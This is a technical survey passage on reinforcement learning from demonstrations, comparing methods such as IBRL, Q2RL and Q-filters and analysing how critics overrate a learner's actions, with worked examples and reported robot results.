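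Because the clone stays frozen, a badly trained critic can reject its actions but can't ruin it the way the cloned actors were ruined in the stacking experiments. *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and Yu, 2023) gives this protection as a reason for freezing a policy trained on recorded data and adding a second one to learn from practice. A clone can also propose an action in any state, but its proposals are only guesses in states the demonstrator never visited, whereas a mentor could be asked to act there.

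### Imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning

In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (IBRL), Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023) let the critic choose in two places. When acting, the learner executes whichever proposal has the higher value:

a\* = argmax Q(s,a), over a in { a_IL, a_RL }

Here a_IL is the clone's action and a_RL is the actor's. The learner makes the same choice when it computes the critic's training target:

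Q(s,a) ← r + γ max( Q(s′,a′_IL), Q(s′,a′_RL) )

An ordinary actor-critic target uses only the actor's action. Suppose that in the next state the clone's action is worth 0.6 and the untrained actor's is worth 0.1, with no reward yet and a discount factor of 0.99. The ordinary target is 0.099 and IBRL's is 0.594. The higher figure is more realistic because the learner will probably execute the clone's action there. (Which policy a critic should assume will act next is a wider question.)

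The replay buffer starts with the demonstrations, and the actor learns only from the critic's gradient. There is no cloning loss, so nobody has to tune its weight or schedule.

If the learner always executes the higher-valued proposal and the critic initially rates the best action below the clone's, the learner may never try that action and so never correct the estimate. The soft variant of IBRL avoids this by sampling between the two proposals, both when acting and in the training target, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ). Hu and colleagues set β to 10. Their tasks give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so accurate values lie between 0 and 1. The learner executes a proposal 73% of the time if its value is 0.1 higher than the other's, and more than 99% of the time if it is 0.5 higher.

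The soft variant worked better when the learner received positions and angles directly. It wasn't needed with camera images, possibly because each update to an image network also changes the values of many other actions.

### How well IBRL works

Hu and colleagues compared IBRL with two strong learners. RLPD draws half of every training batch from the demonstrations, and the other learner fine-tunes a cloned actor with a cloning loss that fades as the critic's value estimates shift in favor of the new policy. On four fairly easy simulated tasks, IBRL and the fine-tuned actor did about equally well. On a harder task, fitting a square nut over a peg using camera images, only IBRL succeeded within 500,000 steps, while the other two stayed below 60% success.

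When a real robot had to hang a cloth on a hook, the clone succeeded in 65% of 20 trials, IBRL in 85%, and the better of the two competing methods in 35%. When the task was to pick up a block that started at the edge of the camera's view, IBRL succeeded 95% of the time and the clone never did.

Removing either of the critic's two choices made IBRL worse, and removing the one in the training target hurt more. Much of the benefit therefore comes from better value estimates, not just better actions during practice. Some of IBRL's lead also came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the actor network during training. Both rival methods failed completely without dropout on the simulated tasks with direct position readings. Adding it let them essentially solve the one task where this was tested, though more slowly than IBRL.

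At first, the untrained critic overrated some of the actor's actions, as also happened in Bøhn and colleagues' tests of the Q-filter, so IBRL selected the clone less often. In IBRL, though, the robot carries out the overrated actions, which leads to some bad moves but lets the critic correct its estimates from the results. IBRL then selected the clone more often, and in most tasks less often again as the actor improved. It never stopped selecting the clone entirely, so the trained robot still needs both the clone and the critic.

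Hu and colleagues also tried policies cloned from less proficient people, which succeeded less than half as often as the usual ones. With these policies, IBRL performed worse at first but eventually did about as well as with the usual ones. However, the replay buffer still contained the proficient demonstrations, so this doesn't show what happens when all the demonstrations are poor.

### Q2RL gives the clone its own value function

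IBRL's critic learns that the clone's actions are good mainly from the demonstrations in the buffer, but companies often share a trained clone without its training data. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues designed Q2RL for this situation in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026). Q2RL estimates the clone's Q-function from a few trial runs and the clone's action probabilities.

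The derivation assumes that the demonstrator's actions follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a)/α ) / Z(s)

As before, α sets the randomness and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a)/α − log Z(s)

Averaging both sides over the clone's actions turns the left side into −H(s), where H(s) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the clone's choices are. The right side becomes V(s)/α − log Z(s), where V(s) is the clone's average return from that state. Subtracting this average from the previous equation removes Z(s) and leaves

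Q(s,a) = V(s) + α [ log π(a|s) + H(s) ]

Q2RL gets V(s) by running the clone, usually 50 or 100 times, and fitting a network to the returns. The clone supplies the other two terms. Dodeja and colleagues set α to 1.

In this formula, the trial runs measure how well the clone does from a state, but the relative scores of the actions there depend only on the clone's probabilities. A mistake that the demonstrator made consistently would still score above V(s). The actor's action can still be chosen, because V(s) is low wherever the clone usually fails.

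Q2RL freezes this estimate as Q_BC and trains a second critic, Q_RL, to match it before practice begins. From then on only Q_RL changes. The learner executes the clone's action when

Q_BC(s,a_BC) > Q_RL(s,a_RL)

and the actor's action otherwise. Bøhn and colleagues' modified filter also used a frozen value function for the demonstrator, but only to decide when to copy. Q2RL's actor has a cloning loss as well, with a weight of 0.1 to 0.3.

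The table gives success rates at the end of training for simulation and at each method's best checkpoint for the real robot. The second column shows whether the buffer contained recorded data when practice began.

| Task | Data in buffer | Clone | IBRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, simulated | No | 69% | 50% | 91% |
| Door, simulated | No | 50% | 0% | 87% |
| Moving a can, simulated | Yes | 60% | 54% | 85% |
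| Square nut, simulated | Yes | 58% | 94% | 81% |
| Square nut, simulated | No | 58% | 0% | 76% |
| Inserting a peg, real | Yes | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a pipe, real | Yes | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Sorting parts into a tray, real | Yes | 35% | 0% | 70% |

Each real-robot result comes from 20 trials after at most two and a half hours of practice. While learning the peg task, the robot running IBRL twice pressed so hard against the board that it shut down. This never happened with Q2RL, though that may be partly due to the cloning loss.

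The comparison probably understates how well IBRL performs. Hu and colleagues had solved the can task from camera images with IBRL, but it ended at 3% when Dodeja and colleagues ran it. They suspect that the original's specialized image network explains the gap. IBRL also finished ahead of Q2RL on the square nut task when it had data. The evidence for Q2RL is strongest without data, where IBRL learned almost nothing on the can, nut and cube-lifting tasks, while Q2RL ended well above the clone on all three.

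On the simulated door, another method, WSRL, reached 100%, but it did so by exploiting the simulator with movements a real hand couldn't make. Q2RL grasped the handle and then opened the door, much as the demonstrator had.

Scoring both proposals with Q_RL alone made Q2RL much worse. With the frozen score, starting Q_RL from random values instead of the estimate made little difference. To test the Boltzmann assumption, the team gave Q2RL clones whose variation came only from added noise. Success dropped at first and then recovered, but they tried this only on lifting a cube, one of the easiest tasks.

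### When different critics score the two actions

Comparing values from separate critics is sound if both are accurate. A theorem in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) covers a learner that estimates the value function of each of several fixed policies and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the learner does at most 2ε/(1−γ) worse than the best of those policies. But this bound is loose when γ is high. At γ = 0.99 it is 200ε, so with a reward of −1 per step, an error of 0.5 allows a loss of 100, the whole range of possible values. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to Q2RL, because it assumes fixed policies and Q2RL's actor keeps changing.

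One critic has an advantage here, because an error that affects both proposals equally cancels out. With two critics it may not. These examples use a reward of −1 per step:

| Case | True values (clone, actor) | Scores (clone, actor) | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, both scores 3 too low | −10, −12 | −13, −15 | Clone, correctly |
| Two critics, frozen score 3 too low | −10, −12 | −13, −12 | Actor, wrongly |
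| Two critics, frozen score 3 too high | −12, −10 | −9, −10 | Clone, wrongly |

The second row shows a wrongful override. More practice with the same action won't fix it, because the actor's score is already right and the clone's never changes. In the last row, the learner keeps passing over a better action. A single trainable critic would eventually lower the clone's score after training on the results. Freezing the clone's score keeps Q_RL's errors from affecting it but makes the frozen critic's errors permanent.

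Q2RL has at least three possible sources of such errors. One is the choice of α = 1. For a clone that outputs a bell curve over seven motor commands, the bracket in the formula is 3.5 for its most typical action, so that action scores 3.5 above V(s). Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply V(s) by ten but leave the 3.5 unchanged. The decision to override therefore depends partly on the units of the reward. (The paper's printed formula for the bell curve's log-probability lacks a minus sign, which this calculation restores.)

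The entropy term can also bias the comparison. The real robot's clones output mixtures of several bell curves, which have no simple entropy formula, so Dodeja and colleagues used an upper bound, which inflates the frozen scores. Q_RL starts with the same inflation but can lose it as the robot practices, which would tilt later comparisons toward the clone.

The parts-sorting task shows that trial runs can also be misleading. The team estimated the clone's values from episodes with one part in each bin, where the clone succeeded 95% of the time. They then trained and tested with two parts per bin in new places, where the clone succeeded only 35% of the time, so the frozen scores were probably too high. Q2RL still doubled the clone's success rate, but the high scores may have led it to execute the clone's action in some states where the actor's was better.

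Using a single critic doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Shen and Sloth (2025), in *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace some of IBRL's failures to states outside the demonstrations, where the critic has no data on the clone's actions and may rate them below an overrated proposal from the actor. Their rule instead compares the clone's mean value in demonstrated states with the actor's mean value in states from the replay buffer.

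On a simulated drawer task with a sparse reward, the new rule raised IBRL's average reward from 683 to 2,475. Replacing IBRL's learning algorithm with one that encourages varied actions raised it to 2,150, and both changes together raised it to 3,053. The differences were small on a bucket-loading task. Shen and Sloth used only two random seeds per task. The new rule also rates the clone in the states best covered by its training, and that rating may be a poor guide to how the clone will perform in the robot's current state. Shen and Sloth acknowledge that the rule may keep selecting the clone even if it responds badly after drifting off course.

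Calibrated Q-learning addresses the problem while training the critic. As *RankQ* (2026) explains, it lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, but never below the estimated value of a reference policy. The method may need more varied data than a few successful demonstrations provide. When Dodeja and colleagues trained a learner this way on the real peg demonstrations, it succeeded in 10% to 20% of trials, while the clone succeeded in 70%.

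### Choosing for each robot in a team

*Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (IBMARL; Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) extends IBRL to teams of robots. Each robot has a clone and an actor that each propose an action, so a team of three has eight possible combinations. Critics with information about the whole team score every combination, and the learner samples one, with higher-scoring combinations more likely to be picked.

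The robots have to work without those critics after training, so each actor must perform well enough on its own. IBMARL pulls each actor toward its clone's action, more strongly where the critics give the clones' actions higher values. On a simulated task where two robots move a ball through a narrow corridor, the actors alone had an average return of −112 when trained without this pull, while the combined policy, with the critics still choosing, scored −82. With the pull, the actors alone and the combined policy both scored −69, slightly better than the demonstrator's −71.

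Choosing separately for each robot mattered on only one of four tasks, in which the robots push a package together. On that task, the clones were often right for some robots and wrong for others in the same state. IBMARL scored 21.3, compared with 15.3 when the critics had to choose either all the clones' actions or all the actors' actions. The demonstrator scored 37.2.

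## How the critic comes to overrate the learner's own action

The Q-filter, IBRL and Q2RL all choose between two actions by comparing their estimated values. This comparison can wrongly favor the learner's action for three reasons. The learner picked that action because its estimate was high, and a high estimate is more likely to be an overestimate. The critic may also have little or no data on the action. Finally, most critics score the demonstrator's action as if the learner would take over right afterwards, which can make a good first step look bad.

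### Picking the highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose the demonstrated action is worth 1.0 in some state, and ten alternatives are each worth 0.9. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, so no single estimate is biased. But the learner picks the alternative with the highest estimate, and the highest of ten such estimates averages about 1.21. This highest estimate exceeds the estimate for the demonstrated action about 81% of the time, and each resulting override reduces the return by 0.1.

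| Number of alternatives | Average estimate of the best-looking one | How often it beats the demonstrated action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 36% |
| 10 | 1.21 | 81% |
| 100 | 1.40 | 97% |

The demonstrated action gets no such boost. With ten alternatives, halving the critic's errors to 0.1 only lowers the rate of wrongful overrides to 68%. The same effect biased the Q-filter toward the actor's actions in tests by Bøhn and colleagues.

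van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that the cause of the errors doesn't matter. Take m actions that are all equally good, with estimates that are right on average but have a mean squared error of C. The highest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(m−1)), which is 0.067 for ten actions and errors of 0.2. In one test they fitted curves to exact, noise-free samples of the true values. The highest of ten fitted values was still too high almost everywhere, because the curves were wrong between the samples.

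An error that was the same for every action would do no harm, but in practice the errors differ. On six Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that a standard deep Q-learner ended up with value estimates well above the returns it earned. In the two most extreme cases, its scores dropped when the overestimation began.

Their remedy is to choose an action with one set of values and score it with another. In the worked example, if a second critic with independent errors scores both the chosen alternative and the demonstrated action, the alternative's score averages 0.9 again and the rate of wrongful overrides falls from 81% to 36%. The rate doesn't fall further because errors of this size often reverse the order of two actions whose values differ by only 0.1.

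In practice, though, critics are rarely independent. DQfD scores the chosen action with an older copy of the same network, which *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes as only a partial remedy. A correction can also go too far, so that the learner underrates its own good actions and keeps copying the demonstrator's mistakes. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) reports experiments in which replacing overestimation with underestimation did not always improve results.

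### Actions missing from the data

The example assumed that the critic is equally accurate about every action. A demonstrator's recordings contain hardly any actions except the demonstrator's own, so the errors are usually largest for the alternatives. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term extrapolation error for this problem and showed how severe it can be. They trained Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient to control a simulated one-legged robot from fixed data, without letting it try anything itself. They used three datasets:

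- Final buffer: everything that another learner did during a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise (0.5) added to its actions for variety.
- Concurrent: the data of another learner that trained at the same time for a million steps, with a noise level of 0.1. Both learners used the same algorithm and drew on the same data.
- Imitation: a million steps from a fully trained expert.

In all three cases the offline learner did much worse than the policy that had collected the data. The concurrent case is the most striking, because the offline learner fell behind in every trial even though both learners trained on the same data. The only difference was that the data didn't come from the offline learner's own actions. With expert data, the offline learner soon moved to actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

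As in the corridor example for DQfD, the Bellman update spreads these errors backwards. If the value of a missing action is too high by 2 and the discount factor is 0.99, the error adds 1.98 to the target one step earlier and can still add 1.81 ten steps back. So even states that the recordings cover well get wrong values.

The errors can also compound. As Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, raising one action's value in a neural network tends to raise the values of similar actions, including the overrated one. Suppose the network's value for an untried action is always 5% above its value for the recorded one, and each state leads to a similar state. With a discount factor of 0.99, every round of updates then multiplies the value by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. Even with no reward, a value of 10 grows to about 69 in 50 rounds.

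A small example from Fujimoto and colleagues shows how missing data can lead a learner to override a perfect demonstrator. There are two states, A and B. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in A and nothing in B, and action 0 never gives a reward. The demonstrator takes action 1 in A, which leads to B, and then action 0 in B, which leads back to A. With a discount factor of 0.9, these two steps are worth 5.26 and 4.74. The learner estimates an action's value from recorded examples of that action, and its only example of action 1 comes from A. It therefore values action 1 at 5.26 in B as well, chooses it over the demonstrator's action 0, and keeps taking it there for no reward.

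In continuous action spaces, missing data can lead a policy to choose actions at the limits of the robot's range. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured this on several standard datasets by training a critic and then a policy that maximized the critic's value. The table shows the average action size as a fraction of the maximum.

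| Dataset | Recorded actions | Value-maximizing actions |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 |

A typical neural network extrapolates in a nearly straight line beyond its data. If its value estimates are rising where the recorded actions end, they keep rising up to the action limit. This critic had learned only from recorded pairs of states and actions, so untried actions had never entered its targets. Maximizing over those actions afterwards was still enough to select ones it overrated. Layer normalization, which keeps a network's internal signals at a steady scale, hardly changed the figures.

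The method proposed there trains the critic to give very low values to commands far outside the robot's range, so that its values fall toward the limits of that range. It also multiplies the rewards, which, combined with layer normalization, makes the network distinguish more sharply between recorded and unrecorded actions.

### Who the critic assumes will act next

Suppose a learner stands at a narrow bridge. Getting across is worth 10, falling is worth -10, and waiting on the near side is worth 2. The demonstrator steps onto the bridge and always crosses safely. Two moves remain after the first step, and the learner gets each right only half the time.

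Most critics estimate an action's value as if the learner's own policy takes over after it. After the demonstrator's first step, the learner would cross safely with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, so the step is worth ¼ × 10 − ¾ × 10 = −5. Waiting is worth 2, so the critic rates waiting above the demonstrator's step.

| Who makes the last two moves | Value of stepping onto the bridge | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
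| The learner, right 50% of the time | −5 | 2 |
| The learner, right 90% of the time | 6.2 | 2 |
| The demonstrator | 10 | 2 |

The −5 correctly predicts what this learner would earn, but it doesn't measure how good the demonstrator's plan is. Stepping onto the bridge looks better than waiting only once the learner gets each move right more than about 77% of the time, and a learner that waits doesn't practice those moves.

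The Q-filter can recover if the recordings cover the whole crossing. At the last move, the demonstrator's action leads straight to the reward, so an accurate critic rates it above the actor's unreliable one and the learner copies it. That raises the value of the move before it, and eventually of the first step, so the learner masters the crossing from the far end backwards.

Without the cloning loss, the block-stacking learner of Nair and colleagues stopped early, and it faced the same problem as the learner at the bridge. The demonstrations in its buffer gave it data on the higher rewards, but nothing made it keep copying the risky moves until it was good at them.

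Another solution is to change which policy's future actions the critic's values are based on. IBRL's training target uses the better of the clone's and the actor's next actions, and Q2RL's frozen critic estimates the return if the clone continues. With a perfect clone, both would value the first step at 10. That is correct if the clone makes the other two moves, but too high if the learner has to finish alone, because the learner would fall three times out of four.

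*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a clone only approximates the expert, so its returns may differ from those in the expert's recordings. The method therefore runs the clone and trains the critic on the results. If the clone got each move on the bridge right 90% of the time, its runs would give a value of 6.2, compared with 10 from the recordings.

### How an inexperienced critic ruins a cloned actor

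A cloned actor is especially vulnerable when the critic is untrained, as Nair and colleagues found when the first round of training ruined their block-stacking clone. An untrained critic's gradients are unrelated to reward, but the actor follows them anyway. Adam probably made this worse, because it rescales gradients and can turn even a weak one into a sizable step. The actor can therefore leave the demonstrated behavior before the critic has learned to assign that behavior a high value.

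Dimitrov and Spigler (2026) reproduced this kind of collapse in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* and then examined the critic. Their learner chooses daily drug doses for a simulated tumor with drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells. A cure requires keeping the tumor below 5% of its maximum size for 200 consecutive days. The demonstrator, a hand-tuned controller based on optimal control theory, waits for the resistant cells to decline, gives the full dose, and then holds a steady quarter dose. A policy cloned from 500 of its treatments cured all 30 test cases.

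The team then trained the clone further with Soft Actor-Critic, a common method that also rewards varied behavior. The cure rate fell from 100% to 0% within 1,000 updates in all 15 runs, across five settings of the reward for variety. TD3, which has no such reward, collapsed in the same way. The trained policy gave a low dose from the first day and kept the sensitive cells at about 30% of the maximum tumor size instead of curing the tumor.

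A critic taken from after the collapse assigned a higher value to the collapsed policy's dose than to the demonstrator's in 96% of the states the demonstrator passed through, even though the team used the lower of two critics' estimates. The gap averaged 0.35 while the demonstrator was waiting and 1.83 during the steady quarter dose, when precision matters most. With ten other starting conditions, the share of such states was about 95%.

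Dimitrov and Spigler interpret this as the critic misjudging the demonstrator's doses. The bridge suggests that the critic may be partly right. The critic scores a dose assuming that the collapsed policy, which never achieves a cure, will choose all the later ones. One good dose followed by months of poor ones might not be worth much. The measurement also can't establish what started the collapse, because they made it afterward. They acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

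Penalizing the actor for moving away from the clone didn't help, even at the highest of three strengths. This is weaker evidence against cloning losses than it seems, because the strongest penalty was about as large as one day's reward, while the critic's values sum rewards over hundreds of days. In the block-stacking experiments, by contrast, the cloning loss had far more weight than the critic's value. Dimitrov and Spigler also didn't test RLPD, which keeps training on the demonstrations.

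Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) found that training the critic before practice, a seemingly obvious fix, gave little or no benefit and slowed learning on several tasks. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, they started from cloned policies on six robot tasks and compared a critic trained on the recordings with one that started from random values. They argue that the trained critic learns the value of the cloned policy's behavior, while practice needs the values for a better policy. The two sets of values still differed when the cloned policy already succeeded nearly 100% of the time, although they ranked actions similarly.

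In these tests, the learner never sends the critic's gradient into the cloned policy, so a random critic didn't ruin the clones. The learner instead trains a second, smaller policy to make limited changes to the clone's actions, and the critic picks from the original and changed actions. Dong and colleagues filled the buffer with trial runs from several different clones, so that the critic had more than one action to compare in similar states. This improved performance by an average of 26% over training the critic on the recordings.

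*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) also supports using a new critic. On a block-moving task, a critic carried over from offline training kept giving low values during practice, while a new critic's values rose quickly and matched the practicing policy's returns more closely.

Critic errors do more damage when the policy responds more strongly to the critic. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) considers policies that multiply a pretrained policy's probabilities by exp(βQ), and proves a bound on the resulting policy error that grows exponentially with β times the largest critic error. If values can be off by 0.2 in either direction, the relative probability of two actions can be off by a factor of about 1.5 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 10. A small β limits the damage but also limits improvement, as a high temperature does in weighted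 cloning.

### When acting on an error corrects it

A learner that can practice will often fix an overestimate by acting on it, as IBRL did early in training. In the example with ten alternatives, suppose one trial reveals an action's true value. On average, 3.6 alternatives look better than the demonstrated action, so the learner makes three or four poor choices before it has tried them all.

Underestimates are harder to correct. In 31% of cases, the critic rates the demonstrated action below 0.9. In those cases, the learner settles on an alternative even after correcting all the overestimates, and it has no reason to try the demonstrated action again. It needs random exploration or demonstrations in its buffer to find the mistake. Similarly, waiting at the bridge returns 2, as the critic predicted, so a learner that acts on that estimate never discovers that crossing could be worth 10.

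Correction can also come too slowly to prevent harm. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gave the critic extra inputs that described each state and action in more detail. On a simulated four-legged robot, the learner's reward then sometimes dropped sharply, and the drops coincided with jumps in the estimated values. This was extrapolation error, even though the learner was free to practice. The paper's fix was to limit each target to the range of values the critic gives to actions in the data, which keeps the estimates stable until experience corrects them.

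An offline learner can't try the overrated action, so it gets no corrections. Even when a learner can try the action, the harm may be irreversible. If falling off the bridge wrecks the robot, the trial that would correct the overestimate also ends the training. An overdose can permanently harm a patient. In such cases, the learner has to avoid the error before acting.

### Making the learner more cautious

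A second critic helps less when both critics lack the same data. Gulcehre and colleagues trained learners on recorded Atari play, then compared the learners' value estimates with the returns the learners earned when playing. Double Q-learning still overestimated severely, and the overestimation grew as the training data shrank.

Conservative critics are designed to lower the value estimates of actions that are rare or absent in the data. In the worked example, subtracting 0.3 from all ten alternatives would cut wrongful overrides from 81% to 34%. But if the state had only one alternative, and it was truly worth 1.2, the same penalty would cut the learner's chance of finding this improvement from 76% to 36%.

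The penalty causes another problem when practice begins. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, explain that a conservative critic's values can jump when ordinary updates replace the pessimistic ones, especially for unfamiliar actions. They first tried re-estimating the values without pessimism before practice, but performance still fell sharply at the start and never recovered, because the highest-valued actions were often not the ones the policy favored. Learning became stable once they also capped the values of other actions relative to the value of the policy's most likely action. The cap relies on the offline policy being good, since it can also hold down the value of a better action.

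Caution can also go into the Bellman target. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, shift the learner's next action slightly before the critic scores it, toward nearby actions where a pair of critics gives high values and agrees. This keeps some of the worst errors from spreading to earlier states. (Critics' disagreement can also serve as a test before the learner departs from a demonstration.)

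Another approach is to evaluate only the behavior in the data. Gulcehre and colleagues train the critic with the next recorded action instead of the one with the highest estimated value, which Q-learning would use, so untried actions never enter the targets. The learner departs from the recorded behavior just once, after training, when it takes the highest-valued action in each state. On nine Atari games, this did about as well as double Q-learning with all the data and considerably better with small samples.

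Taking the highest value at the end can still select an overrated action, as happened with the critic that drove policies to the edge of the action range. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore added a margin loss much like DQfD's, giving more weight to recordings that earned high returns. The added loss improved their Atari results more than the change in targets did. Taking the highest value only at the end also gives up some improvement, because one departure from the recorded behavior may not be enough to reach the best policy.

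On a navigation task in a 3D game world, plain cloning beat every offline reinforcement learner that Gulcehre and colleagues trained on clean expert recordings. When they replaced a quarter of the expert's actions with random ones, cloning got much worse and their own method overtook it. An expert who rarely varies gives the critic the least data on alternative actions, so the critic's estimates may be least reliable when there is little reason to override the demonstrator.

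Fujimoto and colleagues restrict which actions the learner may consider. One network generates actions similar to the recorded ones, another adjusts each by a limited amount, and the learner takes the one with the highest estimated value. They tested this on 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. The learner clearly outperformed this noisy demonstrator, while plain cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly. On expert data, allowing larger adjustments made the value estimates less stable and lowered performance.

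*QF3*, from October 2026, lets the critic change the policy only near actions in the replay buffer. Its policy turns random noise into an action step by step. In training, the learner mixes a recorded action with noise and predicts in one step the action the policy would reach from there. If the policy's direction of movement differs too much from the one that leads to the recorded action, the learner drops the critic's gradient. It does this separately for each dimension of the action, such as one joint of the robot. A cloning loss pulls the policy toward the recorded action throughout.

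If the recorded gripper command is 0.6, the mixture is half noise, and the limit on the difference in direction is 0.5, the critic's gradient applies only to commands within 0.25 of 0.6. It can move a policy output of 0.45 further, but at 0.2 only the cloning loss applies, and it pulls the output back toward 0.6. QF3 therefore resolves large disagreements between the critic and the data in favor of the data. This is almost the reverse of the Q-filter, which drops the cloning loss when the critic scores the actor's action above the demonstrator's.

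Without this limit, training a simulated humanoid from scratch collapsed, even with a learning rate ten times lower. A pretrained policy that could already do its task almost stopped succeeding within 100,000 steps before it recovered. The limit stayed active after the critic had improved. On the humanoid, 81% to 83% of action dimensions received the critic's gradient at the three points measured. Practice with QF3 raised a pretrained policy's success rate at putting bottles in a bin from 91% to 95% and made its successful attempts 22% faster.

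Before fine-tuning with QF3 on three other robot tasks, the team trained the critic alone for 20,000 to 100,000 steps on the pretrained policy's own attempts, because the method is sensitive to an untrained critic. They also found it important to add a loss that keeps the policy near its pretrained version. The limit doesn't tie the learner to the demonstrator permanently, because the buffer fills with the learner's own actions and the region the critic can influence moves with them. But the limit can't help when the critic is wrong about actions close to the recorded ones, where a small difference in force may determine whether a part fits or breaks.

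## Measuring the critic's uncertainty before departing from a demonstration

If the critic's largest possible error were known, the learner could avoid wrongful overrides. It would depart from the demonstrator only when the estimated value of its own action exceeded that of the demonstrator's action by a wide enough margin.

Suppose every estimate is within ε of the truth. Write Q for the critic's estimates, q for the true values, a_E for the demonstrated action and a_L for the learner's. Then q(a_L) is at least Q(a_L) − ε, and q(a_E) is at most Q(a_E) + ε. Subtracting gives

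q(a_L) − q(a_E) ≥ Q(a_L) − Q(a_E) − 2ε

If each of the critic's value estimates is within ε of the true value, the learner's action is better than the demonstrator's whenever its estimate is higher by more than 2ε. With a smaller gap, the demonstrator's action could be better. For example, at ε = 0.3, estimates of 1.5 for the learner's action and 1.0 for the demonstrator's are compatible with true values of 1.2 and 1.3.

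The guarantee holds even when the learner picks the highest of many estimates, because ε limits the error of every estimate. But it can also make the learner reject real improvements. In the earlier example with ten alternatives, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, so all eleven estimates are within 0.6 of the truth about 97% of the time. A learner that set ε to 0.6 would require a lead of 1.2. Since errors can also shrink a real lead by 2ε, only an improvement of more than 4ε, here 2.4, is sure to pass.

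The rule also protects only against errors in the estimates. At the narrow bridge, the critic correctly valued the first step at −5 and waiting at 2, given how badly the learner would cross. Waiting's lead of 7 would pass almost any margin, so the learner would wait and never learn to cross.

### A tolerance in the Q-filter

In practice nobody knows ε, and the simplest substitute is a margin that the designer sets by hand. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, added one to the Q-filter. Their learner applies the cloning loss when

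Q(s,a_E) > Q(s,π(s)) − τ |Q(s,π(s))|

where π(s) is the actor's action and τ is a small fraction, 0.02 in simulation and 0.1 on a real robot. The learner therefore keeps copying unless its own action looks better by more than 2% or 10% of its estimated value. With τ = 0, this is the original Q-filter.

One experiment compared a tolerance of τ = 0.02 with no tolerance (τ = 0) on a simulated arm that pushes a block across a table, using 120 human demonstrations. Without the tolerance, the filter rejected most of the demonstrations and the arm learned more slowly. Only successful episodes went into the demonstration buffer, so many of the rejected actions were probably good.

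This fits what Bøhn and colleagues found about nearly equal values. In their setting, copying one good action might change a value from −35.1 to −34.8. A 2% tolerance is about 0.7 at that scale, so the learner would keep copying even if the critic ranked the two actions in the wrong order.

However, the tolerance grows with the value, not with the critic's error. A tolerance of 2% meets the 2ε condition only if the critic's errors stay below 1% of the value. When values are close to zero, as they can be before the critic has learned about any reward, the tolerance is almost zero too. Rigter and colleagues suggest starting with a large τ and shrinking it, which would make the margin another schedule.

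The same robot uses uncertainty in the opposite way when it decides who should control an episode. Here the human is a mentor the robot can ask to take over. The robot uses earlier results in similar states to estimate each controller's chance of success p and the standard deviation σ of that estimate. It then adds σ to p and selects the controller with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is 5 for a failure and 1 for a human demonstration, which the robot assumes always succeeds. If the learned policy has p = 0.7 and σ = 0.15, its expected penalty is 5 × (1 − 0.7 − 0.15) = 0.75. This is less than the penalty of 1 for asking the human, so the learned policy takes control. Without the added σ, its expected penalty would be 1.5, and the human would take control.

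So doubt about the learned policy makes the robot more willing to use it. That is reasonable when the robot can recover from a failure with only some lost time and learns something new from it. With this method, a real robot that had to drive through a partly closed door had a total cost of 442 over 400 episodes. The total cost was 517 when the robot received the same 142 demonstrations all at the start, though each figure comes from a single run.

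### Comparing lower bounds

An early method estimated the uncertainty from counts instead of setting a margin by hand. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, study a learner that watches a demonstrator move from state to state but can't see its actions. The learner knows the reward in every state and has to find out where its actions lead. It counts the outcomes of its own actions and the demonstrator's moves, and puts both into one Bellman update:

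V(s) = R(s) + γ max { max_a Σ_t Pr_o(t|s,a) V(t), Σ_t Pr_m(t|s) V(t) }

Pr_o is the learner's estimate of where its own action a leads, and Pr_m is its estimate of where the demonstrator goes from s. The demonstrator needn't share the learner's goals, because the update uses only the learner's own rewards.

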